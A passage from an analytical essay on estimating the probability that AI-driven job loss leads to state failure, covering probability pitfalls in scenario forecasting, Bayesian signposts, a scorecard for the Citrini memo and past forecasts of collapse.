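The experts whom Tetlock called *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, did worst, with probabilities that added up to 2.09 on average. In the rest of his research, foxes had forecast better than *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything. After the exercise, the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to one, but their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

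An invented example shows why the adjustment may not help. Suppose an expert first estimates a 20 per cent chance that a country will break up and an 80 per cent chance that it will survive. She then considers eight ways it could break up and gives each 12 per cent, which makes 96 per cent. She considers only two ways it could survive and gives them 62 per cent in total. The sum is 158 per cent. Dividing each estimate by 1.58 brings the total to 100 per cent, but leaves the chance of a break-up at 61 per cent. That is about three times her original estimate, because she considered more ways for the country to break up than to survive.

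The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that a similar exercise on the Japanese economy also raised estimates for events that didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. He concludes that it is easy to make people too open-minded. Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are a mistake whatever the outcome, but two topics provide little evidence about accuracy. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had raised the chance of secession may not have been a bad judge.

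Someone who reads Citrini's memo, *Three Futures* and several similar accounts in one week is in much the same position as Tetlock's experts. Few people write equally detailed stories in which a government introduces a new tax and manages to keep functioning. It would help to write some, and to estimate the total chance of state failure before dividing it among the ways it could happen.

### How multiplication can give too low an answer

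The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and concludes that the event is very unlikely. His main example is Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won the nomination the next year.

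One surprise can't show that a 2 per cent forecast was wrong, but Yudkowsky also has three broader objections. Jeff Kaufman quotes and answers them in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016).

First, forecasters fail to use conditional probabilities. If Trump has survived four stages, Silver was wrong about something in the voters, and Trump should seem more likely to survive the fifth. Even people who know this find it hard to revise their beliefs enough in response to a victory they have only imagined.

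When steps in a chain share a cause, the whole chain can be much likelier than the product of their average chances. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the invented country's politics are paralysed, and three steps each need the government to fail. Each step has a 60 per cent chance if politics are paralysed and a 10 per cent chance if they aren't, which averages 25 per cent. Multiplying 25 per cent three times gives 1.6 per cent. But once the first step has happened, paralysis is 72 per cent likely, so the second step has a 46 per cent chance. After two steps, the third has a 57 per cent chance. The chance of all three is therefore 6.6 per cent, about four times as high.

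The second objection is that an event may not need every stage on the list, because it could come about in other ways. The third is that people prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make any event look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 11 per cent, and 20 stages give 1 per cent. An alarmist can make disaster look likely by listing many independent routes to it. If readers accept a 5 per cent chance for each of ten routes, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

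Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In it, Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, saw only one realistic route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He admits that his first version had too many categories of "other" failure, which added up to 75 per cent. He also points out that businesses routinely predict how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total.

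Kaufman is right that the method is sound, but the probabilities in his business example are easier to estimate than those in most forecasts. A company can measure how many visitors reach each stage, whereas nobody has watched a rich country pass through steps 1 to 4 of the worked pathway. A forecaster has to imagine a government that has not paid its staff for a year and has not been rescued by a neighbour. That state would be in much worse condition than any rich democracy today, so the low figures for steps 5 and 6 may not reflect everything that has already gone wrong. The total of 0.2 per cent is much less precise than it looks, because doubling the last three conditional probabilities, to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, raises it eightfold, to 1.5 per cent.

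### Adding up the routes

A forecaster can find the chance of state failure by any route by dividing the possibilities into routes that can't happen together, multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the results. In the example below, a default has a 6 per cent chance of leading to collapse, whichever route led to the default (0.2 × 0.3, as in steps 5 and 6). Without a default, the state has a 0.3 per cent chance of failing in another way, such as through a war. All the figures remain illustrative.

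| Route to state failure | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The full worked pathway | 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.06 | 0.19% |
| Jobs and revenue lost, but no restrictions on compute | 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.06 | 0.12% |
| Jobs lost and revenue steady, but default for other reasons | 0.24 × 0.10 × 0.06 | 0.14% |
| No mass job loss, but default for other reasons | 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.06 | 0.18% |
| No default | 0.894 × 0.003 | 0.27% |
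| Total | | 0.90% |

In each of the first four rows, the first number is the chance of the conditions described, and the second is the chance of default under them. In the last row, 0.894 is the chance of no default on any route.

The total is nearly five times the probability of the worked pathway. It is about half the 1.7 per cent base rate, so either the table leaves out some routes or the base rate is too high for this country. Neither figure is reliable enough to show which explanation is right, but comparing them keeps a forecaster from trusting one method alone.

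The worked pathway in the table is very unlikely, but the chance of state failure by any route is 1.4 per cent if AI removes the jobs and 0.6 per cent if it doesn't. On these numbers, mass displacement more than doubles the risk, so an author can be right that AI makes state failure more likely even if the detailed story is almost certainly wrong.

### Does a scenario need a probability?

Many scenario planners would reject this calculation. They write several stories to make people notice dangers and options they would otherwise miss. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on the method, adds that scenarios can overlap and needn't cover every possibility. If so, their probabilities need not add up to one.

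Planners can also argue that the numbers would be worthless at long range. According to the CIA's *Limits of Prediction*, analysts do quite well when they extrapolate from the present. But even experienced ones are reduced to "throwing darts" when they forecast a break from the norm or change over a longer period, and state failure in a rich country by 2055 would be both.

Forecasters reply that readers supply a probability even when the author gives none. Derbyshire and colleagues found some evidence for this in an experiment where people gave nearly the same ranges for "plausible" values as for "probable" ones. A stated probability at least lets others see what the author believes and correct it.

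Forecasters also say that scenarios without numbers are hard to act on. An article in Lawfare gives the example of "Urban Outbreak 19", a US Naval War College war game about a respiratory epidemic, held in September 2019. The game identified important decisions but produced no usable probabilities, and the Covid-19 pandemic began a few months later. The example is less persuasive than it sounds, because an honest estimate of the chance of a pandemic in the following year would probably have been low, and officials might have taken it as a reason to do nothing.

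*Value of Precision* (2017) uses 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to test the common objection that exact probabilities add only "arbitrary detail" to political judgements. Rounding the forecasts into the rough categories that analysts express in words, such as "likely", consistently made them less accurate. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts for 2055.

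In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and his co-authors scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. State failure is more like a border change than the spread of nuclear weapons, so the result is discouraging for anyone who would rely on experts' probability estimates.

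Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes how anchoring, in which a first estimate of a risk influences all later ones, distorts scenario work even when planners leave out probabilities. Anchoring is more likely when planners use a single scenario, but using several doesn't prevent it.

Climate scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether scenarios should be given probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would then make their own guesses, with less knowledge than the people who had built the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the scenarios' developers, answered that emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities the way natural processes do.

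Later events mostly supported Schneider. Researchers and journalists often presented RCP8.5, a later high-emissions scenario, as "business as usual", the course the world would follow without new policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading because the scenario assumed a fivefold rise in coal use by 2100. They asked scenario developers to say how likely different outcomes were. Many readers had mistaken an extreme case for the expected one, though the scenario was still useful for testing how the climate responds to strong warming.

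Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines create a different problem. They focus attention on a few causal chains, so people overlook other ways to reach the same result. People then overestimate the story's likelihood and underestimate the range of possible outcomes. For state failure, this suggests estimating the probability of the outcome, as in the table of routes, rather than the probability of a particular story. A story with enough names and dates has a probability close to zero, so estimating it is not very informative.

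Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, try to reconcile scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. They consider scenarios too broad and forecasts too narrow, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), so they derive clusters of short-range questions from each scenario and ask forecasters to put probabilities on the answers. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turn this into a routine for the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners write scenarios, divide them into drivers and observable signals, and keep the questions whose answers would be most useful. They then add the forecasters' probabilities and reasons to the scenarios, and revise a scenario if an answer contradicts an important assumption.

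This makes the scenario easier to correct, but it doesn't produce a probability for the distant outcome. Someone still has to judge how much a forecast of next year's tax revenue implies about 2055.

In April 2026, a RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) took a position closer to the planners' view. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact estimates to plan around. They compare this to defence planning, where a government prepares for a war over Taiwan because it would be terrible and hard to handle, even if people disagree about how likely it is.

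They have good reason to distrust exact estimates, since the field has few forecasts old enough to check. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for a similar event, the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. But respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, so at least some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. An author could use the same survey to support or reject step 1 of the worked pathway, depending on which question he quoted.

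The comparison with defence planning works best for cheap preparations. Any government can afford to write a plan for a cut in its chip supply. Building its own chip factories would cost many billions, and a government can't weigh that against other uses of the money without some idea of how likely a cut is.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, because a government can learn little from a 20 per cent chance of disaster about how to change that chance. For example, the table of routes shows that if a new tax prevented step 2 and everything else stayed the same, the total chance of state failure would fall from 0.90 to 0.70 per cent. The tax would remove less than a quarter of the risk, even though it would block the worked pathway completely.

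### Barriers and recovery

Pathways often omit why nobody stops the damage and why it lasts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a form of failure-mode analysis to look for such omissions. They trace how a failure would spread and ask why each barrier in its way wouldn't hold. They study human extinction and other permanent catastrophes, and they give no probabilities, but their main requirement also applies to state failure. Each step from one event to the next needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't support the rest.

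| Question for the author | Answer in the worked pathway |
|---|---|
| How does the first failure spread? | Lost office jobs reduce tax revenue, and foreign AI suppliers book many of the profits abroad |
| Why does intervention fail? | The government doesn't replace the revenue, and the central bank, the IMF and neighbours do too little |
| Why does the damage reach the state itself? | Unpaid forces disobey, although Greece's did not |
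| Why does recovery fail? | The pathway gives no reason |

The last answer shows a gap in the worked pathway, which ends when central authority collapses and doesn't cover how long the collapse lasts. Duration varies widely. Albania restored order within months in 1997, while Somalia went without a central government for more than 20 years. A scenario in which the collapse lasts a decade needs a seventh step, with its own mechanism. If that step had a 30 per cent chance, the total probability would fall from 0.19 to 0.06 per cent.

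A checklist like this can also produce the multiple-stage fallacy. The 0.4 for a default already includes the possibility that the central bank or the IMF steps in, so multiplying again by the chance that no rescue comes would count the same obstacle twice. Barriers may also fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from it. In the invented country, a finance ministry that had lost its lenders' trust would struggle to do either.

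### Probabilities from language models

Language models can now write a detailed pathway in seconds, so readers will probably see many more such pathways. What the models write needs checking. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' review, and the researchers had to correct references to papers that didn't exist, outdated facts and claims with too little support. A weak link in an imagined future is harder to catch than a false reference, because there are few facts a reader can look up.

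In a 2024 study, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked language models for the probabilities of related events. The answers often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human errors. The same year, Bowen Jiang and co-authors tested models on disguised versions of the Linda problem. Changing superficial details, such as names, affected how well the models did, which suggests that some had learned to recognise the famous puzzle rather than apply the rule behind it.

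Daniel Paleka and co-authors developed a way to test forecasts before the outcomes are known. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a gambler could bet against both at those odds and be sure of a profit. The size of that profit measures how inconsistent the model is. Paleka and co-authors found that more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately on questions that could be checked.

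All three studies used models that are well out of date, so their error rates may not apply to the models of late 2026. The tests are easy to repeat on a new model. Someone could ask it for the chance that the invented country defaults by 2043 and then, in a separate conversation, for the chance that it suffers a chip embargo and defaults by 2043. Averaged over many attempts, the second answer should never be higher than the first. The conversations should be separate because a model given both questions together can adjust one answer to fit the other. A model that passes may still be badly wrong, since estimates of 40 per cent for failure and 60 per cent for survival are consistent with each other even if both are far from the truth.

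## How do dated signposts test a pathway?

Anyone who estimates the probability of state failure in 2055 will have to revise the estimate many times before then. Signposts show when to revise it and by how much, as long as the forecaster chooses them before seeing how they turn out.

### What makes a signpost useful

A good signpost uses a measure that somebody other than the pathway's author publishes and that critics can check. It has a threshold and a date from the start, and it leaves people enough time to act. It must also be much more likely to appear if the pathway is under way than if a rival explanation is true.

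Signposts that appear earlier often provide weaker evidence. A rise in youth unemployment leaves decades to act, but it could have many other causes. If police refused orders across half the country, that would be excellent evidence of state failure, but it would come too late to be much use.

RAND made signposts part of *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method that James Dewar and his colleagues developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both essential to it and likely to fail during its lifetime. For each one, they choose signposts that would show the assumption failing. They then look for *shaping actions*, which help to keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. A finance ministry could apply this to a long-term budget that relies on taxing wages. Falling labour-tax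 receipts would be a signpost, a hiring subsidy would be a shaping action, and a profits tax that parliament had drafted but not yet introduced would be a hedging action.

Intelligence agencies start from an opponent's plan instead of their own. During the Cold War, American analysts kept lists of things the Soviet Union would probably do before an attack, such as cancelling leave and moving fuel forward. The KGB also kept lists, but some of its indicators were poor. From 1981 it asked officers in London to report, among other things, how many lights were on at night in the Ministry of Defence. Lit windows might mean war planning, but they could equally mean that staff were finishing a late budget or that cleaners were at work. Richards Heuer, who wrote a manual for CIA analysts, compared such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but doesn't identify the illness.

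### Updating the probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a pathway a 2 per cent chance. She thinks a signpost has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the pathway is under way and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The chance that the pathway is under way and the signpost appears is 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012. The chance that the signpost appears without the pathway is 0.98 × 0.2, or 0.196. If she sees the signpost, the pathway's probability rises to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.196), or 5.8 per cent.

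Using odds is quicker. The signpost is three times as likely to appear on the pathway as off it, so seeing it triples the odds of being on the pathway, from 2:98 to 6:98.

| What the forecaster sees | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 2.0% |
| The first signpost | 3 | 5.8% |
| The first and a second, independent one | 3 × 3 | 15.5% |
| The first and a second that measures the same thing | 3 × 1.06 | 6.1% |
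| The first signpost's date passes without it | 0.5 | 1.0% |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. If a labour survey has already shown a fall in office jobs, payroll records will almost certainly show one too, whatever the cause. The table assumes that the chance of this is then 0.95 if the pathway is under way and 0.90 if it is not, so the payroll records add almost no evidence for the pathway.

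The last row shows why a missed signpost must count against the pathway. The signpost had a 0.4 chance of failing to appear on the pathway and a 0.8 chance off it, so a miss halves the odds. Before the forecaster looks, there is a 20.8 per cent chance that her estimate will rise to 5.8 per cent and a 79.2 per cent chance that it will fall to 1.0 per cent. The weighted average is the 2 per cent she started with. Someone who would raise the estimate after a hit but leave it unchanged after a miss should have started with a higher number.

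A missed step is stronger evidence against a pathway than a missed signpost. If AI has not removed 15 per cent of cognitive jobs by the end of 2032, the worked pathway has failed. A version with later dates would be a new claim and would need its own probability.

Two hits also raise the probability of an unlikely pathway by fewer percentage points than that of a likely one. The worked pathway's illustrative probability was 0.19 per cent, and hits on two independent signposts of this strength would raise it only to 1.7 per cent.

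### Choosing questions by what the answers would change

Nobody can follow every possible signpost. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to choose among them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that would change that estimate considerably. Each event had to have at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. In some cases that chance assumed another event had happened first, which gives the method its branching structure.

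The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast of extinction.

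A dramatic event can have little value of this kind because it is so unlikely. Suppose a second signpost has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on the pathway and a 0.1 per cent chance off it. Seeing it would raise the probability from 2 to about 50 per cent, but there is only a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing it. The average expected change is about 0.2 percentage points. For the first signpost in the table it is 1.6 points, about eight times as much. (This is a simpler measure than the institute's own.)

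McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times more informative (p = 0.025). One of the best asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do things like freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5 per cent of adults from voting in a national election. Even the highest-scoring question provided only 6.3 per cent of the information a perfect one would.

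The result is promising but rests on eight people's quick judgements about very small probabilities. It also measures how much they expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the answers are known. The interviews took a lot of work, so the full method is mainly suitable for important questions with generous funding.

Anyone using the method for state failure would need to hold new interviews rather than reuse the existing questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which also covers a dispute over extinction, found that near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to be strong cruxes. These effects matter much more for state failure, because lost jobs and revenue are steps in the worked pathway. Worried and sceptical participants also found different questions informative, so an author who wants to persuade sceptics should ask them which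 signposts would change their minds.

### Six signposts for the worked pathway

Each signpost below is dated earlier than the step it belongs to. The thresholds are judgements, and a critic can propose others, but only before the data come in.

| Step and deadline | Source | Threshold and date | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jobs, 2032 | Labour force survey | In 2030, cognitive jobs per working-age adult are at least 7 per cent below 2026 | A recession: other jobs per adult must be down by less than 2 per cent |
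| 2. Revenue, 2036 | OECD revenue statistics | In 2033, labour-tax receipts relative to GDP are at least 12 per cent below 2026, and total tax revenue is at least 1 per cent of GDP lower | A deliberate tax cut: the fall must remain when the budget watchdog recalculates it at 2026 tax rates |
| 3. Compute, 2038 | The supplier government's official journal | By the end of 2035, a rule limiting the country's access to chips or cloud services has applied for six months | A world shortage: the rule must leave most other buyers free |
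| 4. Default, 2043 | Central bank data on bond yields | By the end of 2040, the country has paid at least 4 percentage points more than the currency union's safest member on ten-year debt for six months | A crisis across the union: most other members must pay less than 2 points extra |
| 5. Disobedience, 2048 | Treasury accounts and court rulings | By the end of 2045, a region has withheld tax for three months after the highest court ordered it to pay | An ordinary dispute over money, which should end with the ruling |
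| 6. Collapse, 2055 | Electoral commission | By the end of 2052, a national election takes place without voting in districts that hold 10 per cent of the population | A flood, epidemic or boycott: the police and tax offices there must have closed too |

The first threshold is based on a comparison with Korinek and colleagues. In their substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by about 4 per cent by 2030, so a 7 per cent fall would suggest a faster decline. The pathway could miss this signpost and still catch up in the next two years, so a miss would make the pathway less likely without ruling it out.

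The euro crisis suggests that crossing the fourth signpost's 4-point line is a serious warning of default, though default is far from certain. Greece crossed the line in 2010 and defaulted on its private lenders in 2012. Ireland and Portugal also crossed it, but rescue loans kept them from defaulting.

A signpost also needs a rule for missing data. A government that stops publishing figures isn't necessarily in trouble. The United States, for example, has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a budget dispute shut down much of the government and the survey didn't take place. A missing figure should count as a hit only for the last two steps, and only if the author has said so beforehand.

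### What the newest figures show

An invented country has no statistics, so these readings come from real ones, mainly the United States, which publishes job figures quickly.

US unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent in the year to November 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force, which consists of people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about 1.04 million over the same year. The number of unemployed fell by about 0.9 million, so the number of people in work hardly changed in this survey. Retirements and tighter immigration may explain much of the labour force's decline, but displaced workers who stop looking for a job would also lower the unemployment rate, so the first signpost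 counts jobs instead of unemployed people.

Total employment can mislead in the other direction. Office work could shrink for some time while the total holds up, because building AI takes workers. Spending on data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Factories and construction firms, which had cut jobs in 2025, together added almost 200,000 in the first ten months of 2026.

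The figures for office work are mixed. NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026) puts October's layoff rate in the information sector at 2.7 per cent, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic. But layoffs fell more in professional and business services than in any other sector.

Employment among young workers may provide an earlier signal. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, found no such gap in unemployment among exposed workers of all ages. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably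 by mid-2027.

Both findings could be right. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first office job doesn't count as an unemployed office worker. The main rival explanation for the youth gap is that technology firms hired too many people in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors allow for shocks that hit whole firms, which answers part of this objection.

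The labour share has moved the most. *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), from Wilsoniumite, a private website that Claude partly writes, reports that an index of labour's share of US business output fell by 3.3 points in a year to 93.4, its lowest since records began in 1947. A proportionate fall would take about two percentage points off a labour share of 60 per cent, more than the fall by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. But one year's fall may not last. High inflation, rather than AI, could also explain it, because prices had been rising by 3.8 per cent a year and pay by only 3.0 per cent, according to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026). The second signpost also requires a fall in tax receipts, which a lower labour share alone doesn't show.

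The chip rule that the United States withdrew in May 2025 would not have met the third signpost, which requires a control to be in force for six months. China's government remains firmly in charge after years of chip controls, so even a control that met the signpost would be little evidence of state failure unless the country affected had already lost jobs and revenue.

Governments are paying more to borrow. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports a US ten-year yield of 5.08 per cent on 2 December, and Wilsoniumite put Britain's 30-year yield at 6.02 per cent in October. Expensive oil, inflation and an expected rise in US interest rates explain much of this without any loss of tax revenue to AI. France is a better comparison for the invented country because it shares a currency. On 6 October it paid 1.28 percentage points more than Germany to borrow, which is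 high by its recent standards but far below the 4-point threshold.

These readings give little reason yet to change the worked pathway's probability. Korinek and colleagues note that labour-market data showing little change fit both a modest scenario and the very start of an extreme one, because nearly all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027.

### Scoring the Citrini memo so far

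Several of the dates in the memo from Citrini Research have now arrived.

| Checkpoint in the memo | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 close to 8,000 by October 2026 | Record close of 7,818.93 on 6 October | Hit |
| S&P 500 peaks in October 2026 | 7,297.07 on 4 December | Correct so far |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | True of the Nasdaq 100, not of the Composite | Unclear |
| Job openings below 5.5 million, down 15 per cent in a year | 7.7 million in October, up by 569,000 | Miss |
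| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 | Miss |
| Real wages fall for most of 2026 | Pay was rising more slowly than prices in autumn | Partly supported |
| Adverts for software, finance and consulting jobs fall sharply in November and December | All adverts on Indeed up 7.9 per cent on the year | Open, but doubtful |
| Ten-year yield falls from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent over four months | 5.08 per cent on 2 December | Open, but very unlikely |

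The memo's most striking success is its prediction of the share-price peak. The S&P 500 reached its record close on the date given in finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Is Just Shy of a Record* (2026), and by early December it had fallen 6.7 per cent from that level, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Closing Report* (2026). This fall is much smaller than the crash in the memo, and a rise of a little over 7 per cent from the December level would set a new record and make the prediction of the peak wrong. A rising market also fits the view that AI will make most people richer, so the level of the index doesn't help to choose between that view and the memo's.

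The result for the Nasdaq depends on which index is meant. The Nasdaq 100 was above 31,000 on 6 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). The broader Nasdaq Composite closed at 26,169 on 26 October, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 10/26/2026* (2026). The memo refers only to "the Nasdaq", which usually means the Composite.

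The job openings matter more because they test the loop of layoffs and falling spending. EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) quotes the official annual increase, and Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026) gives 6.9 million as the low point in March, so openings stayed well above 5.5 million. Suppose they had a 70 per cent chance of falling that far if the loop was running on schedule, and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. The miss then cuts the odds that the loop is on schedule by more than two-thirds. The ratio of unemployed people to openings is hardly a separate miss, since it uses the same count of openings.

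The fall in real wages only weakly supports the memo, because inflation caused it. In the memo, the trouble is too little spending. That also makes bond yields fall in the memo, but the actual yield has risen.

The next test is whether the US economy shrinks in the first two quarters of 2027, as it does in the memo. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In the memo, new claims for unemployment benefit then reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027. The actual figure was about 200,000 in early October 2026. The loop could still begin later than Citrini imagined, but that would be a different scenario.

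### How signposts fail

Authors sometimes move a threshold after seeing the data, often without meaning to. This could easily happen with the Nasdaq checkpoint, since a supporter could choose one index and a critic the other. Data revisions create the same problem. The first estimate for September 2026 showed 60,000 new American jobs, but a later one showed 3,000. Whether a signpost set at 50,000 was met would depend on the estimate used, so the author has to say in advance which one counts.

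Other measures rise in nearly every scenario. Bond yields can rise because a government is losing its tax base, because oil is expensive, or because AI is making the economy grow faster. Using many indicators doesn't solve this. Wilsoniumite gives each of its 29 indicators a fixed trigger, which is good practice, and by 7 October eight had reached theirs. Four of these concern borrowing costs and a fifth is the price of oil, so a single energy shock could account for much of the total. Some indicators would also reach their triggers by chance. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so in a normal year, at least one of the 29 would be triggered in 95 per cent of years.

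A warning can also prevent the thing it warns of. If labour-tax receipts in the invented country fell by 12 per cent and parliament responded with a tax on profits, the pathway would stop at step 2. The signpost would have worked, but the forecast would look like a false alarm. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised its army after warnings of an Egyptian attack, and no attack came. Israel's head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely, appeared to have been right. When the signs returned in the autumn, he again thought war unlikely, and on 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked.

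Authors can reduce this problem by making two forecasts, one for a government that responds and one for a government that doesn't, and by saying in advance what would count as a response. Otherwise they could explain away every miss by claiming their warning worked. If parliament passes the tax, the second forecast no longer applies to that country, but authors can still test it on similar countries that did nothing.

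## Have earlier forecasts of breakdown come true?

Signposts let people test a forecast long before its end date. Several older forecasts of breakdown have run long enough to be compared with events. Some relied on causes that also appear in pathways from AI to state failure, such as machines that replace workers and governments whose commitments outgrow their income.

| Forecast | Deadline | Mechanism | Result so far |
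|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Engels, 1840s: capitalism breaks down | None fixed | Machines replace workers, who can then buy less | Machines replaced many workers, but capitalism survived |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: industry and population collapse | Before 2100 | Resources run down or pollution builds up | Growth has continued |
| Collins, 1980: Soviet power declines | None fixed | Geopolitical overextension | The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 |
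| Turchin, 2010: instability grows in the United States and western Europe | 2020 | Low relative wages, rivalry among elites, weak state finances | More protests and riots, no state failure |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: AI transforms the world within a few years | About 2027 | AI speeds up AI research | AI has advanced at 65–90 per cent of the forecast pace |

### The Soviet Union

Collins presented his forecast of Soviet decline in 1980, when Americans were more inclined to expect to lose the Cold War than to win it, according to *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, an email to other sociologists, confirms that Collins wrote the essay around 1980 and, as far as he knew, first published it in 1986. As late as early 1989, only a few theorists, and not the most influential, could imagine where events in Eastern Europe might lead, according to a remark by Achim Siegel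 that Brzechczyn quotes in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu* (on two forecasts of the fall of real socialism).

Collins got the outcome right, but his forecast didn't name a year. Overextension weakens a state over decades, so a Soviet collapse in 2010 would have fitted his theory about as well as the one in 1991. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik was more specific. In a 1970 essay, he asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and he expected a war with China to bring it down. The war never happened, and the Soviet Union lasted seven years past his date. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1995 that abrupt changes of regime will always surprise us, because people hide their opposition until it is safe to show it. If Kuran is right, Collins was sensible to leave out the date, but this also made his forecast much harder to prove wrong.

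The mechanism is the most disputed part of Collins's forecast. He expected military costs and setbacks abroad to drain the state and discredit its rulers. The Soviet Union did spend heavily on its armed forces, fought a costly war in Afghanistan and lost control of Eastern Europe in 1989, two years before it dissolved. *Two forecasts* treats overextension as important but gives more weight to ideology. Marxist theory required the socialist countries to defeat capitalism economically, and they were visibly failing to do so. Sanderson thought Collins's idea might have merit but wasn't convinced by his explanation, and wrote that the correct prediction "may be a piece of luck".

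Brzechczyn compares Collins with the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, who also foresaw the end of state socialism but traced it to conflict between rulers and citizens. Both causes may have contributed. But if two theories lead to the same correct prediction, the outcome can't show which theory is right. According to Hall, in *On collapse of USSR*, Collins thought world-systems theory, which explains history through unequal relations between rich and poor regions, should also have predicted the collapse. He believed its supporters were too sympathetic to the left to see it.

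The Soviet case shows that forecasters can use a theory of slow-building pressures to identify a vulnerable state years in advance. It provides much less support for predicting AI-driven state failure as a sequence of six dated steps.

### Unrest in the 2010s

In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring "growing instability in the United States and western Europe". He based this forecast on structural-demographic theory and its political stress index. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compared it with data up to 2018.

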